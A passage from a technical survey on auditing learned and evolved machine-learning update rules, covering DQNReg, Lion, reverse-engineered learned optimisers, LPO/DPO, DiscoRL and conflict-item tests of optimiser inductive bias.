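Algebra can also expose a bias in a discovered loss function, the quantity that training reduces. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao et al., 2021) evolved new losses, starting from the loss of DQN, a standard algorithm. A DQN agent learns an action value, Q, which estimates the total future reward after an action. Its target, Y, is the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the best value available next. DQN's loss is (Q − Y)², and one of the evolved losses, DQNReg, is (Q − Y)² + 0.1Q.

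The added term penalizes high values, so DQNReg underestimates values. Co-Reyes and colleagues found that in several environments its estimates were well below the true values and never converged to them. They suggest that underestimating helps because DQN tends to overestimate. DQNReg matched or beat DQN in almost all their tests, including some tasks in which DQN earned no reward.

Because the target Y stays fixed during each update, DQNReg's loss equals (Q − (Y − 0.05))² plus terms that do not affect the update. This is DQN's loss with 0.05 subtracted from every reward. The resulting reduction in the Q-value builds up over the steps left in an episode. With a discount of 0.99 per step, it reaches about 0.9 twenty steps before the end, which is nearly as large as a final reward of 1.

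DQNReg therefore has a bias towards finishing quickly. This suits the three small grid worlds in which it evolved, where the agent has to unlock doors or avoid obstacles on the way to a goal. It would not suit a task that gives a reward of 0.02 for every step the agent survives. Each of those steps would count as a loss of 0.03 under DQNReg, so the agent would learn to end the episode as soon as it could. An auditor could check the derivation by training ordinary DQN with 0.05 subtracted from every reward, which should give the same results as DQNReg apart from random variation.

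### Lion in recent comparisons

*Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimisers for language models, describes AdamW as still dominant and discusses Lion as one of several alternatives, along with Muon. Ranganath adds that comparisons depend heavily on how carefully people tune each optimiser, and that reported gains may shrink in fairer or larger tests.

The original results already suggested this. Chen, Liang and colleagues found that Lion had no advantage in predicting text when trained on their largest language data set, and they expected little or no benefit with batches of fewer than 64 examples. On ViT-B/16, Lion worked best with batches of 4,096, compared with 256 for AdamW. Their search had used batches of 64, so an auditor could not have predicted from the search tasks that Lion would work best with such large batches.

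### Rules without a comparable analysis

The proof that Lion keeps weights within a fixed limit assumes that the update is bounded and the decay has a fixed strength. The rest of the theory also requires the update to be the gradient of a convex function. Many discovered rules lack one or more of these properties. For example, another program from the search that found Lion multiplies its decay by a number that depends on the loss gradient and the weights. When scaling up all the weights would reduce the loss, that number is negative, so the decay becomes growth and the proof no longer applies.

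An auditor can still try the simplest part of the method on any readable rule by choosing a large weight and comparing the strongest possible outward push with the pull from decay. If the update rule is a trained neural network, someone would first have to recover a formula from the network's weights.

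## Analysing a learning rule stored in neural-network weights

Nobody could find a limit like Lion's, or a preference for short episodes like DQNReg's, by reading a neural network's weights. To understand rules stored this way, researchers have plotted the updates, checked their stability, fitted formulas to them and studied the network's intermediate quantities. Their explanations can look convincing and still be wrong, so the auditor should ask whether anyone has altered the supposed mechanism and seen the predicted effect.

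### Plotting the update function

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained a separate optimiser for each of four tasks. These were linear regression, the Rosenbrock function (a test problem with a narrow, curved valley), a small network that separates two crescents of points, and a convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits. Each optimiser was a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. It handled every parameter of the model separately and received only that parameter's gradient:

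1. new state = F(old state, gradient)
2. new parameter = old parameter + w · (new state)

F is the trained network, and w is a list of trained weights that converts the state into a change. The state here was a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, whereas in ordinary momentum it is a single number.

To plot the update function, an auditor freezes the state, feeds in a range of gradients and records the change in the parameter for each. The slope of the plot at a gradient of zero is the effective step size. Several hand-designed methods have recognisable shapes, and the learned optimisers turned out to share them:

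| Shape of the plot | Hand-designed equivalent | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Flattens for large gradients | Gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update | Strongly on Rosenbrock, hardly at all on linear regression |
| Moves up or down as the state changes | Momentum | All four tasks |
| Becomes shallower after large gradients | RMSProp, which divides by the typical gradient size | Clearest on the first three tasks |
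| Changes slope over time, even when every gradient is zero | A learning-rate schedule | Linear regression and MNIST |

Learned optimisers do not always match gradient clipping exactly. In the MNIST optimiser, beyond a certain point, a larger gradient produces a smaller change. Maheswaranathan and colleagues saw this in several optimisers trained from different random seeds and could not explain its purpose. An audit report that described the mechanism only as "gradient clipping" would omit this behaviour.

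### Linearising the internal state

A made-up optimiser whose state is a single number, h, shows how the rest of the analysis works. At each step, it sets h to tanh(0.9h − 0.1g), where g is the gradient, and then adds h to the parameter. The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and stays between −1 and 1. If the gradients are zero, h shrinks towards 0, which is a fixed point because h stays at 0 once it is there. Near this point, the rule is approximately h ← 0.9h − 0.1g, which is momentum with a step size of 0.1 that keeps 90% of the previous h at each step.

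For a real learned optimiser, Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched numerically for fixed points and calculated the matrix that approximates F near each one. The matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state along certain directions, and their sizes correspond to the 0.9. After ten steps, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.9 retains 35% of a gradient's influence, and one with 0.99 retains 90%. On the first three tasks, the optimisers relied almost entirely on one or two directions. The MNIST optimiser used several and had a line of fixed points.

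The approximation is inaccurate when gradients are large. If the made-up optimiser receives a gradient of −10 at every step, the linear version predicts that h will settle at 10, but it settles at about 0.95. At that state, the effective step size is 0.05 instead of 0.1. The same formula therefore behaves like momentum near its fixed point, like clipping when gradients are large, and like an adaptive method after a run of large gradients. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the adaptive behaviour by the same method, holding the gradient at various values and seeing where the state settled.

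The researchers found the schedules by feeding the learned optimiser only zeros. Its state drifted from its starting value to a fixed point, in effect acting as a clock, and the effective step size rose and then fell along the way. Like AutoML-Zero's shrinking steps, this schedule may not suit longer runs, because the researchers chose tasks that needed only about two hundred steps. The score, the average training loss over the run, also favoured quick progress. On linear regression, the learned optimiser had a better average than tuned momentum, but momentum was still reducing the loss late in the run.

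The momentum explanation held up well when tested in one case. The researchers took a learned optimiser for linear regression that performed about as well as momentum and ran its dynamics along only the dominant direction. This reduced version matched the full network almost exactly, and its two constants matched the best values for momentum, which can be derived theoretically for this task. But with further training the learned optimiser eventually outperformed momentum, so the test covers a version that had not yet gained its advantage. Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the mechanisms work together in the finished optimisers.

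Their evidence is weakest for a pattern in the MNIST optimiser, which used smaller steps for biases (the constants added inside a network's units) than for weights, and larger steps in later layers. The optimiser had no input that identified the layer or the type of parameter. Biases tended to have larger gradients, so the optimiser may have responded to gradient size, but the researchers call the finding "correlative, not causal". An auditor could take the recorded gradients of a weight, scale them up to the size typical of a bias, and feed them to the optimiser. If the optimiser's state then followed the path it usually takes for a bias, gradient size would be enough to explain the difference between biases and weights.

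### Stability on a noisy quadratic

Learned optimisers often diverge when people train a model for more steps than the search used. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, study why with a bowl-shaped loss whose minimum jumps about at random, which imitates the noise from training on random batches. The matrix H holds the curvatures of the bowl. The update adds two parts together, an ordinary gradient step of size α, which they call the nominal term, and the gradient multiplied by a learned matrix P. On average, each step multiplies the distance from the centre of the bowl by the matrix

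A = I − (αI + P)H,

where I is the identity matrix. Training is stable if every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in size. If any is larger, the error along that direction grows exponentially.

Suppose the bowl has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 10 in the other. The learned part P is −0.05 in the shallow direction, so it moves the parameter uphill there, and 0.1 in the steep one. Training starts one unit from the minimum in both directions, with no noise:

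| α | Multiplier, shallow direction | Multiplier, steep direction | Average loss over 10 steps | Average loss over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.62 |
| 0.08 | 0.97 | −0.8 | 1.24 | 0.72 |
| 0.12 | 0.93 | −1.2 | 61 | 1,200 |

Only the setting in the middle row is stable. Without the nominal term, the error in the shallow direction grows by 5% a step. If the term is too large, each step in the steep direction overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it on the other side.

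A search that scored candidates over ten steps would rank the first row above the second, because the unstable rule removes the error in the steep direction at once and the error in the shallow direction has not yet had time to grow. Calculating the eigenvalues reveals the instability without a longer run.

Harrison and colleagues also give a condition on P itself. Every eigenvalue of P must be at least −α and at most 2/L − α, where L is the largest curvature. In the example, this permits any α from 0.05 to 0.1, although at either end of that range an error neither grows nor shrinks. The condition works when P is symmetric, which is the usual case. The theorem as printed also covers other matrices with real eigenvalues, and for some of these it is wrong. For example, with curvatures of 1 and 0.1, an α of 0, and a P with rows (−1, 2.5) and (−1.5, 3), the eigenvalues of P are 0.5 and 1.5, which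 satisfy the condition, but those of A are 1.13 and 1.57, so errors grow. It is safer to calculate the eigenvalues of A directly.

Instability also makes the search harder. In an unstable run, the effects of a tiny change to P grow with every step, so the gradients the outer loop needs become extremely noisy. In one of the quadratic experiments, a well-chosen nominal term led to a nearly optimal P within 1,000 outer-loop steps, while poor choices took up to a hundred times as long or never produced one.

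### From the analysis to the STAR optimiser

Harrison and colleagues used these results to modify an existing learned optimiser, a network with only 197 weights, and named the new version STAR. They added a conventional step based on Adam (the predecessor of AdamW) and on momentum with several memory lengths, and let the network control the size of that step. During the search, they applied heavy weight decay to the optimiser's own weights, which keeps the learned part small. They also divided the learned part by a running measure of gradient size so that the curvature of the problem would affect it less.

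The original optimiser and STAR, the modified one, were both scored on the first 2,000 steps of training. Beyond that point, the original diverged, while STAR kept working for almost a hundred times as many steps. A version of STAR that had trained only a small network on pictures of clothing could also train a transformer language model with 175 times as many parameters. The original diverged on that task and on three other unfamiliar ones. STAR needed a suitable weight-decay strength, so the new tasks count as held out only if nobody used their results to choose it.

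The two optimisers differ only in the modifications, so comparing them shows that the modifications together cause the improvement. It is less clear that they help for the reason suggested by the quadratic analysis. A neural network's curvature changes as it trains, and Harrison and colleagues say they do not know how closely such training resembles a convex problem. An auditor could track the largest curvature during a run and check whether divergence begins when the update exceeds the limit. Training on a wider range of tasks does not remove the need for such checks, since VeLO, a learned optimiser trained on a far wider range, also failed on some tasks outside it.

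Harrison and colleagues use "inductive bias" to mean an optimiser's tendency to go downhill on the training loss. Stability does not determine an optimiser's bias in Mitchell's sense. In the linear model of the coloured blocks, a stable optimiser could end at any solution that fits.

### The drift function of Learnt Policy Optimisation

If a network computes a function of only a few quantities, people may be able to replace it with a formula. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) did this for one component of PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

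PPO's update depends on two numbers for each action. The ratio r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The advantage A is how much better the action is than the agent's average in the same situation. PPO pushes r up for good actions and down for bad ones, but stops pushing once r has left a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. The same rule can be written as r × A minus a penalty for changing the policy, which is an example of a drift function.

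Lu and colleagues replaced PPO's drift function with a small neural network and called the result Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO). According to a theory called Mirror Learning, an agent's policy keeps improving and approaches the best possible one if the drift function is never negative and is both zero and flat at r = 1. The researchers built the network to meet these conditions whatever its weights are. But the theory assumes that the agent solves each update exactly, while real agents take a few gradient steps.

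The outer loop made random changes to the network's weights, trained agents with each variant, and moved the weights towards the variants whose agents finished with the highest rewards. The main version of LPO started close to PPO's drift function and was trained on one task, teaching a simulated four-legged robot called Ant to run. The researchers also trained a version from scratch on five tasks. It too learned to remove the incentive beyond a threshold, but only for bad actions, and it performed much worse than LPO.

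Since the drift function depends only on r and A, a single heat map can show how it behaves over any chosen range. The map for LPO had two prominent features:

- **Rollback.** Once the probability of a bad action has fallen far enough, LPO pushes it back up, so the agent keeps trying the action occasionally.
- **Cautious optimism.** For good actions, the incentive fades gradually as r rises. It fades fastest when the advantage is extreme, which may be a sign that the agent has misjudged the action.

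### A closed form for the network

Lu and colleagues then wrote a formula with both features and called the algorithm that uses it Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). Its drift function is:

- for A ≥ 0, the larger of 0 and (r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A/2)
- for A < 0, the larger of 0 and A log r − 0.6 tanh((A log r)/0.6)

Differentiating r × A minus this penalty with respect to r gives the incentive to change r. A positive value pushes the action's probability up. The PPO column assumes a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

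| Advantage | Ratio r | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | +1 | +1.00 |
| +1 | 2 | 0 | +0.79 |
| +3 | 2 | 0 | +0.54 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.20 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 |

The cautious optimism appears when an action is already twice as likely as under the old policy: an advantage of 3 then pushes its probability up less than an advantage of 1 does. For an advantage of −1, rollback begins when the action's probability has dropped to about 56% of its old value.

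In tests on eight simulated robot tasks, DPO performed as well as LPO, and both beat PPO on most of them using settings chosen for PPO. LPO had been trained on only one of the eight tasks. These results are stronger evidence than a resemblance between heat maps because DPO matched LPO's performance without the neural network. Rollback and cautious optimism together are therefore enough to reproduce LPO's results on these tasks.

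DPO contains both features, so the comparison does not show whether both are necessary. An auditor could test versions of DPO that each contain only one feature. LPO's heat map also had sharp spikes near r = 1. Adding these spikes to the formula did not improve it, so Lu and colleagues left them out as probable by-products of the network's design.

They also suggest that the two features work by encouraging exploration. On Ant, agents trained with LPO or DPO kept more random policies than agents trained with PPO, but this could be a side effect. PPO has a standard optional bonus for randomness, so an auditor could raise it until the policies were equally random. If PPO still performed worse, exploration could not be the whole explanation.

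### Inputs outside the fitted range

A formula can closely match a network on every input that arose during the search and still be a different rule. Suppose a network's update is tanh(g) and the formula fitted to it is g − g³/3. The two differ by less than 0.001 for gradients between −0.3 and 0.3. For a gradient of 3, however, the network gives 0.995 and the formula gives −6, which moves the parameter in the opposite direction. If the search tasks never produced gradients outside this range of −0.3 to 0.3, training runs on those tasks could not distinguish the two rules, but a new task with larger gradients would.

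LPO and DPO must differ in this way for actions whose probability collapses. With an advantage of −1, DPO's penalty is about 6.3 when r is 0.001 and about 13.2 when r is one in a million, and it keeps growing as r shrinks. LPO's penalty is bounded, because the outputs of its hidden units and the PPO term added to them are both bounded. Rollback may keep agents well away from such ratios, in which case the difference would rarely matter. An auditor could check this by recording the values of r and A that arise on a new task and comparing the network with the formula at those points.

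### Automatic distillation into formulas

Lu and colleagues found their formula by eye. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, automated this step for several learned rules, including LPO and two optimisers, OPEN and a simpler one called No Features. In this method, called symbolic distillation, they fed artificial inputs to each trained network, recorded its outputs, and used an evolutionary search to find the formula that fit those outputs with the smallest squared error.

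| Network | Number of inputs | How the formula performed |
|---|---|---|
| LPO | 7, all calculated from r and A | About as well as the network |
| No Features | 8 | Poorly, with numerical failures on new tasks in one case |
| OPEN without memory | About 20 | Very poorly, with formulas that were almost constant |
| OPEN with memory, and LPG | 20 and 19 at each step | Not attempted |

A rule with memory is harder to describe with a formula because its output also depends on earlier inputs. Including the inputs from just 20 steps would give the formula more than 380 variables. The method therefore works best on rules that an auditor could plot instead. Its formulas also tend to contain many unexplained constants, and Goldie and colleagues rate them as only moderately interpretable.

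Goldie and colleagues found little support for the idea, suggested in the paper that introduced Lion, that symbolic rules might generalise better than neural networks. However, copying a rule into a second neural network of the same size sometimes improved its results on unfamiliar tasks. For the version of LPO that they trained on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, the copy transferred better than the original, although it was trained only to imitate the original's outputs. Apparently, small errors in a copy can change how well a rule transfers, so a close fit is weak evidence that a formula will generalise as the network does. Goldie and colleagues ran the outer loop only once for each rule, so they cannot say how often copying helps.

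### How DiscoRL learns its rule

Symbolic distillation as Goldie and colleagues practised it cannot handle DiscoRL's rule, because the rule has memory and many inputs. Researchers have instead studied the predictions its agents learn to make. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the article in *Nature*, describes the design and gives the main figures.

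A DiscoRL agent outputs a policy, a list of numbers for the current situation, and another list for each possible action. The designers did not assign these lists a meaning, but they did define the agent's estimate of action values and its auxiliary prediction about its policy. LPG had no built-in value estimate.

The update rule is a recurrent network called the meta-network. It reads a short stretch of the agent's outputs and rewards from the last step to the first, then produces targets for the policy and for the two lists. The agent adjusts its parameters to bring its outputs closer to these targets. Because of the reading order, the agent's later predictions can affect the targets for its earlier ones.

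The search began with a meta-network that had random weights and produced useless targets. A large population of agents used it to learn, each in its own environment. The outer loop calculated how their rewards depended on the meta-network's weights by tracing the effect back through a window of recent updates, then changed the weights to increase the rewards. As with LPG, this window may favour changes that increase rewards quickly.

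### Disco57 and Disco103

Oh and colleagues produced two versions of the rule. Disco57 came from a search on 57 Atari games. For Disco103, they added ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Search tasks: interquartile mean of 13.86 | Search tasks: similar |
| ProcGen | Held out: beat published methods | Search tasks: better than Disco57 |
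| DMLab-30 | Held out | Search tasks: better than Disco57 |
| Crafter, a survival game | Held out: competitive | Held out: human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Held out: third place on a 2021 competition's leaderboard | Held out |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Held out | Held out: close to MuZero, a leading hand-designed system |

On the usual Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1. The rule's score of 13.86 beat every published hand-designed rule in the comparison, but the search used the same 57 games, so the score is weak evidence of how well the rule generalises. The results on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack are better evidence.

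Oh and colleagues attribute Disco103's improvement over Disco57 to more numerous and more varied environments. But the search for Disco103 also used nearly twice as much computing. According to the *Nature* summary, it used 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours, while the search for Disco57 used 1,024 for 64 hours. A search on Atari alone with the larger budget would help separate the effect of the environments from that of the extra computing.

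### What DiscoRL's predictions track

The unnamed predictions often rise sharply before an important event, such as a large reward. They also carry information about how random the agent's policy will soon be, and they depend on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value estimate do. Oh and colleagues conclude that the search discovered a new kind of prediction.

These findings are correlations. A prediction that rises before a large reward may help the agent learn to reach it, or may reflect something else on the screen that precedes rewards. An auditor could test this by training agents with the meta-network's input predictions replaced by ones from unrelated moments of play. If the agents learned just as well, the predictions would be contributing little to learning. Replacing only the part that carries information about future randomness would be a more specific test.

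Intervention provides evidence for one mechanism, bootstrapping, which people build into most reinforcement-learning algorithms by hand. When the researchers altered an agent's later predictions, the targets for its current predictions changed considerably. Measuring how much bootstrapping contributes to an agent's final score would require training agents with the connection between later predictions and current targets cut.

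Oh and colleagues have released the weights of Disco103, so other researchers can run such experiments. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines how the rule behaves when an agent has to work with partners who are also learning. Disco103 behaved differently from MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, and the paper describes a 432-run experiment to check whether poor settings were responsible. Choosing the best of nine combinations of step size and exploration bonus barely changed Disco103's results. The gain was 0.001 on one task (95% interval −0.021 to 0.027) and 0.016 on the other (−0.043 to 0.078). The paper concludes that the behaviour is intrinsic to the rule. The experiment makes those two settings an unlikely explanation, but it cannot show which part of the rule is responsible.

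Repeating the search on different environments could show where such behaviour comes from. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used DiscoRL's framework to train a rule on sixteen environments generated by random neural networks. It is not yet clear whether this approach can produce a competitive rule, but even a weak one would be useful for comparison. If its predictions also tracked future randomness in the policy, the tendency would probably come from the framework, which people designed. Otherwise, the human-designed games would be the more likely source.

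## Testing the learner on data that several rules explain

A stable learned optimiser could end at any solution that fits the coloured blocks, so knowing how its update rule changes parameters may not tell an auditor which function it will learn. The auditor can test this directly by training the learner on examples that two rules explain equally well, then querying the trained model on conflict items, which are inputs where the two rules disagree. If the learner was trained on blue cubes and red spheres, the conflict items are blue spheres and red cubes. The test doesn't require the update rule's formula or weights, so it works for an evolved program, a neural network or code from a language model.

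### Designing the test

Auditors can often find candidates for the rival rules in the search record. If the search's tasks contained only blue cubes and red spheres, colour and shape are obvious candidates. Rival rules can also be more abstract. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes models trained to classify strings of parentheses, using data that fit both a rule that the parentheses must nest properly and a rule that only requires equal numbers of opening and closing ones. The string ")(" satisfies only the second rule. When strings like this are scored by the nesting rule, a model that has learned nesting classifies them all correctly, while one that has learned counting gets them all wrong.

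The training data should support both rules equally. If shape predicts every label and colour predicts 95% of them, a learner that follows shape may just be fitting the data better. Blurred photographs can also favour colour, because blur hides a block's outline more than its colour. The auditor should also train the learner on data where only one of the rules works, to confirm that it can learn each of them. Using red cubes and blue spheres in half the runs helps the auditor tell a preference for colour from a preference for blue blocks.

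The auditor keeps the architecture, input encoding and training budget fixed and varies the random seed. The seed usually sets both the initial weights and the order of the examples. The parentheses experiments used a separate seed for the order, making it possible to tell which of the two affects the choice of rule. The auditor then repeats the procedure with a well-understood learner, such as Adam, for comparison.

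The auditor should decide in advance how many runs to do and what counts as following a rule. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's pretraining, sets a threshold of 80% accuracy on conflict items and forbids adding seeds after anyone has read a verdict. Otherwise, a researcher could keep adding runs until the preferred answer appeared.

### An invented example

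As an invented example, suppose an auditor uses an evolved optimiser to train 50 networks on pictures of blue cubes and red spheres, each from a different seed. When tested on red cubes and blue spheres, where shape and colour conflict, 41 networks (82%) follow shape and nine follow colour. The 95% interval for the share that follow shape is about 69% to 90%. This interval is based on 50 observations, one per training run. There would still be 50 if each network were shown 1,000 conflict pictures, because all the answers from one network depend on the same training run.

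The result shows a preference for shape in the whole learner, including its architecture and the way the pictures encode colour. If Adam also produces 40 shape-following networks out of 50, there is no sign that the evolved update rule contributes to the preference. If Adam produces only 20, the difference is 42 percentage points (95% interval roughly 23 to 57), and the update rule probably causes much of the preference.

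Networks may follow neither rule consistently, and an average can hide this. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on language models that learned to form English questions from data that fit two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. When the training mixture mostly encouraged the structural rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on sentences where the rules give different answers. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0%. An auditor should therefore plot the accuracy of each run.

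Internal measurements are not a safe substitute for conflict items. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes a two-layer model trained, with 30 seeds per configuration, on some examples that fitted a shortcut and others that contradicted it. The model did not learn the general rule in any of the 30 runs. In 28 of them, the gradients from the two groups still stopped pulling in opposite directions, which might look like a sign that the model had found a rule covering both.

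### A digit and a pixel

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) used such a test to compare optimisers in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits after adding one bright pixel to each image. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so either the handwriting or the pixel was enough to predict the label. For the conflict items, they put the pixel in the position that matched a different digit.

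Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps on random batches, ended up favouring the handwriting, while Muon ended up favouring the pixel. The researchers chose the best learning rate for each optimiser, and SGD's preference showed no sign of reversing in a run ten times as long.

Their explanation comes from networks with two linear layers and small initial weights. Such a network learns the data's main patterns, each with a strength s. Under gradient descent, the time to learn a pattern is proportional to 1/s, so a pattern of strength 1 takes four times as long as one of strength 4. A simplified version of Muon learns both at the same rate and finishes each in a time proportional to √s, so the weaker pattern takes half as long as the stronger one. If handwriting is the stronger pattern, gradient descent learns only the handwriting at first, whereas Muon also learns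 the pixel from the start.

If this explanation is right, the ranking should also change when the pixel becomes strong enough, and it did. With a faint pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel, but Muon did better as the pixel grew brighter. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) had reported that Adam is less biased than gradient descent towards simple solutions and generalises better when the training data contain misleading correlations. But Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD can beat both Adam and Muon when the misleading feature is weak. An auditor who tried only one brightness could easily generalise wrongly about any of these optimisers.

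They also tested whether a model learns one shared rule or several separate ones. They trained a small transformer to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on steps of −2. The transformer trained with SGD handled the new step almost as well as the familiar step of 2, but those trained with Muon and Adam failed to generalise. The researchers don't claim that this result holds for large language models.

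### Equal error and different predictions

Two models can have the same average error and still disagree about every case. If the right answer is 10, predictions of 9 and 11 are equally wrong. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, looked for such disagreements in forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate the next day. They combined four architectures with three optimisers (SGD, Adam and Muon), trained each combination 13 times, and evaluated the models on 564,795 held-out observations.

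Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 had no statistically detectable difference in average test error. To separate the optimiser's effect from chance, the researchers trained models from the same initial weights with the examples in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons (all but Adam against Muon on the transformer), predictions from different optimisers differed by 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as those from repeated runs of either optimiser. Predictions from different optimisers differed by 5.0% to 16.7% of the typical forecast error, but the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

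The differences can matter to a user. Cortesi and colleagues built share portfolios from two of the forecasts. The portfolios had similar returns for the risk taken, but one required trading 16.3% of its holdings per day and the other 10.5%. The comparison included training data, so it illustrates the consequences but is a weaker guide to future trading.

Failing to detect a difference in error does not prove that the errors are equal. When the researchers tested for equivalence within a margin of 0.005 on their error scale, where most models scored about 0.58, only 31 of the 66 pairs passed. The matched runs also used just three sets of initial weights per architecture. Still, a benchmark score would have missed most of the disagreement in this experiment. Unlike a test between named rival rules, the experiment measures how much two functions differ but does not identify the rule either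 one follows. The researchers partly addressed this by examining which past days influenced the forecasts. In one recurrent architecture, the model relied more on a middle stretch of the history when trained with Muon and more on recent days when trained with Adam.

### Rules and misleading cues

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial tasks with known rules, using SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon. In the voting task, the label is the majority of 17 independent signs, each +1 or −1. An additional cue agrees with the label about 90% of the time in training but only half the time in testing. In the pairs task, the label is the product of two signs, and the relevant pair varies among three possibilities. Its cue agrees with the label about 65% of the time in training. The parity task has no cue, and the label is the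 product of all the signs, so a model that ignores even one of them can do no better than chance.

| Optimiser | Voting task, cue wrong | Pairs task, cue wrong | Parity of ten signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 35.7% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| Adam | 38.3% | 72.3% | 78.1% |
| Muon | 24.7% | 83.4% | 75.0% |

When the cue was wrong, Muon had the lowest accuracy in the voting task and the highest in the pairs task, so whether it relies on misleading cues more than the other optimisers depends on the task. The networks could learn the voting rule, since all three optimisers reached about 80% accuracy after training without the cue. But the cue was right 90% of the time in training, more often than the networks were when they used the votes alone, so using it improved the fit. The overall reliance on the cue is therefore partly a sensible response to the data, though the differences between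 optimisers are still some evidence of their biases.

Another experiment shows that an optimiser's advantage can depend on irrelevant inputs. One pair in the pairs task mattered in only 10% of examples. On those examples, Muon was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 55.6% for SGD. Zhang and Liu then froze the first-layer weights attached to background noise, leaving the noise in the inputs. Both optimisers improved, to 84.4% and 84.9%, and Muon's advantage disappeared. An auditor who had described the advantage as a general ability to learn rare patterns would have missed its dependence on the noise.

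These results come from three seeds per condition. On the parity task, the learning rate selected for Muon was the lowest one available for every problem with seven to twelve signs. Zhang and Liu note that a lower rate might have improved its score.

Training time can also distort a comparison between optimisers. In Zhang and Liu's test on CIFAR-10 photographs, Muon was ahead of SGD on validation images after ten passes through the data but behind it after 200. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing models when their training losses match. When they did this in controlled experiments, most of the effect of changing the learning rate disappeared. But changing how strongly an Adam-like optimiser adjusts step sizes to each parameter's past gradients still clearly changed which parameters received the largest updates. An auditor should report results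 both at equal loss and after equal training, because a user with a fixed budget may care more about the second.

### The argument that optimisers encode bias

Goldblum and colleagues attribute good generalisation mainly to architecture. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of optimiser deserves similar attention, because a neural network's loss has many minima and different optimisers follow different paths, which can end at minima with different properties. The architecture determines which functions a network can represent, but the optimiser helps determine which of them training can reach. For example, a recurrent network may be able to represent a function that gradient descent never finds because the gradients vanish.

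They say that with convex losses, by contrast, the optimiser affects only the speed of training. That is true if the loss has a single lowest point. The linear model of the blocks also has a convex loss, but its lowest points form a line, which is why the step sizes could change its prediction.

Pascanu and colleagues support the argument with experiments on forgetting. They trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels rearranged differently. They tuned each optimiser separately and averaged the results over ten seeds. Networks trained with Shampoo, which takes account of how parameters interact, forgot less of the earlier tasks than those trained with SGD or AdamW from the same initial weights. The Shampoo networks' internal representations also used fewer dimensions.

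They also describe how to build a bias into an optimiser on purpose. If the optimiser multiplies each weight's gradient by the weight's absolute value, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times less than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and people can later remove many of them with little effect on the model.

The researchers consider the objection that changing how a model expresses its weights could have the same effect as changing the optimiser. They accept this, but say the optimiser is sometimes easier to change, especially when fine-tuning a large existing model. Another objection is that systems should learn from data rather than rely on biases people have designed. They reply that existing methods already impose biases, whether or not anyone has noticed them. The experiments are small, and the researchers compare them to thought experiments.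 However, the swaps by Cortesi and colleagues provide separate evidence that an optimiser can change the learned function while barely changing the error.

### The inductive bias probe

A pretrained model can also serve as a learner, because fine-tuning it on a small new data set produces a function. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether pretraining has biased the model towards a particular world model, meaning a description of the hidden state behind the data.

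One of their examples has an agent moving left or right along a line of five positions, starting from the first. The model sees only the moves. "Right, right, left" and "right" both end at the second position, so they share a state. The probe then works as follows:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on a small set of move sequences with the labels of their final positions.
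3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

If the model has a bias towards position, it will give two sequences that end in the same place the same label. It should also often give different labels to sequences that end in different places. The second check is needed because a model that labels everything 0 would pass the first. An LSTM (a recurrent network) and a transformer had both learned to predict legal moves without error, but the LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the two checks, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68 (1 is perfect).

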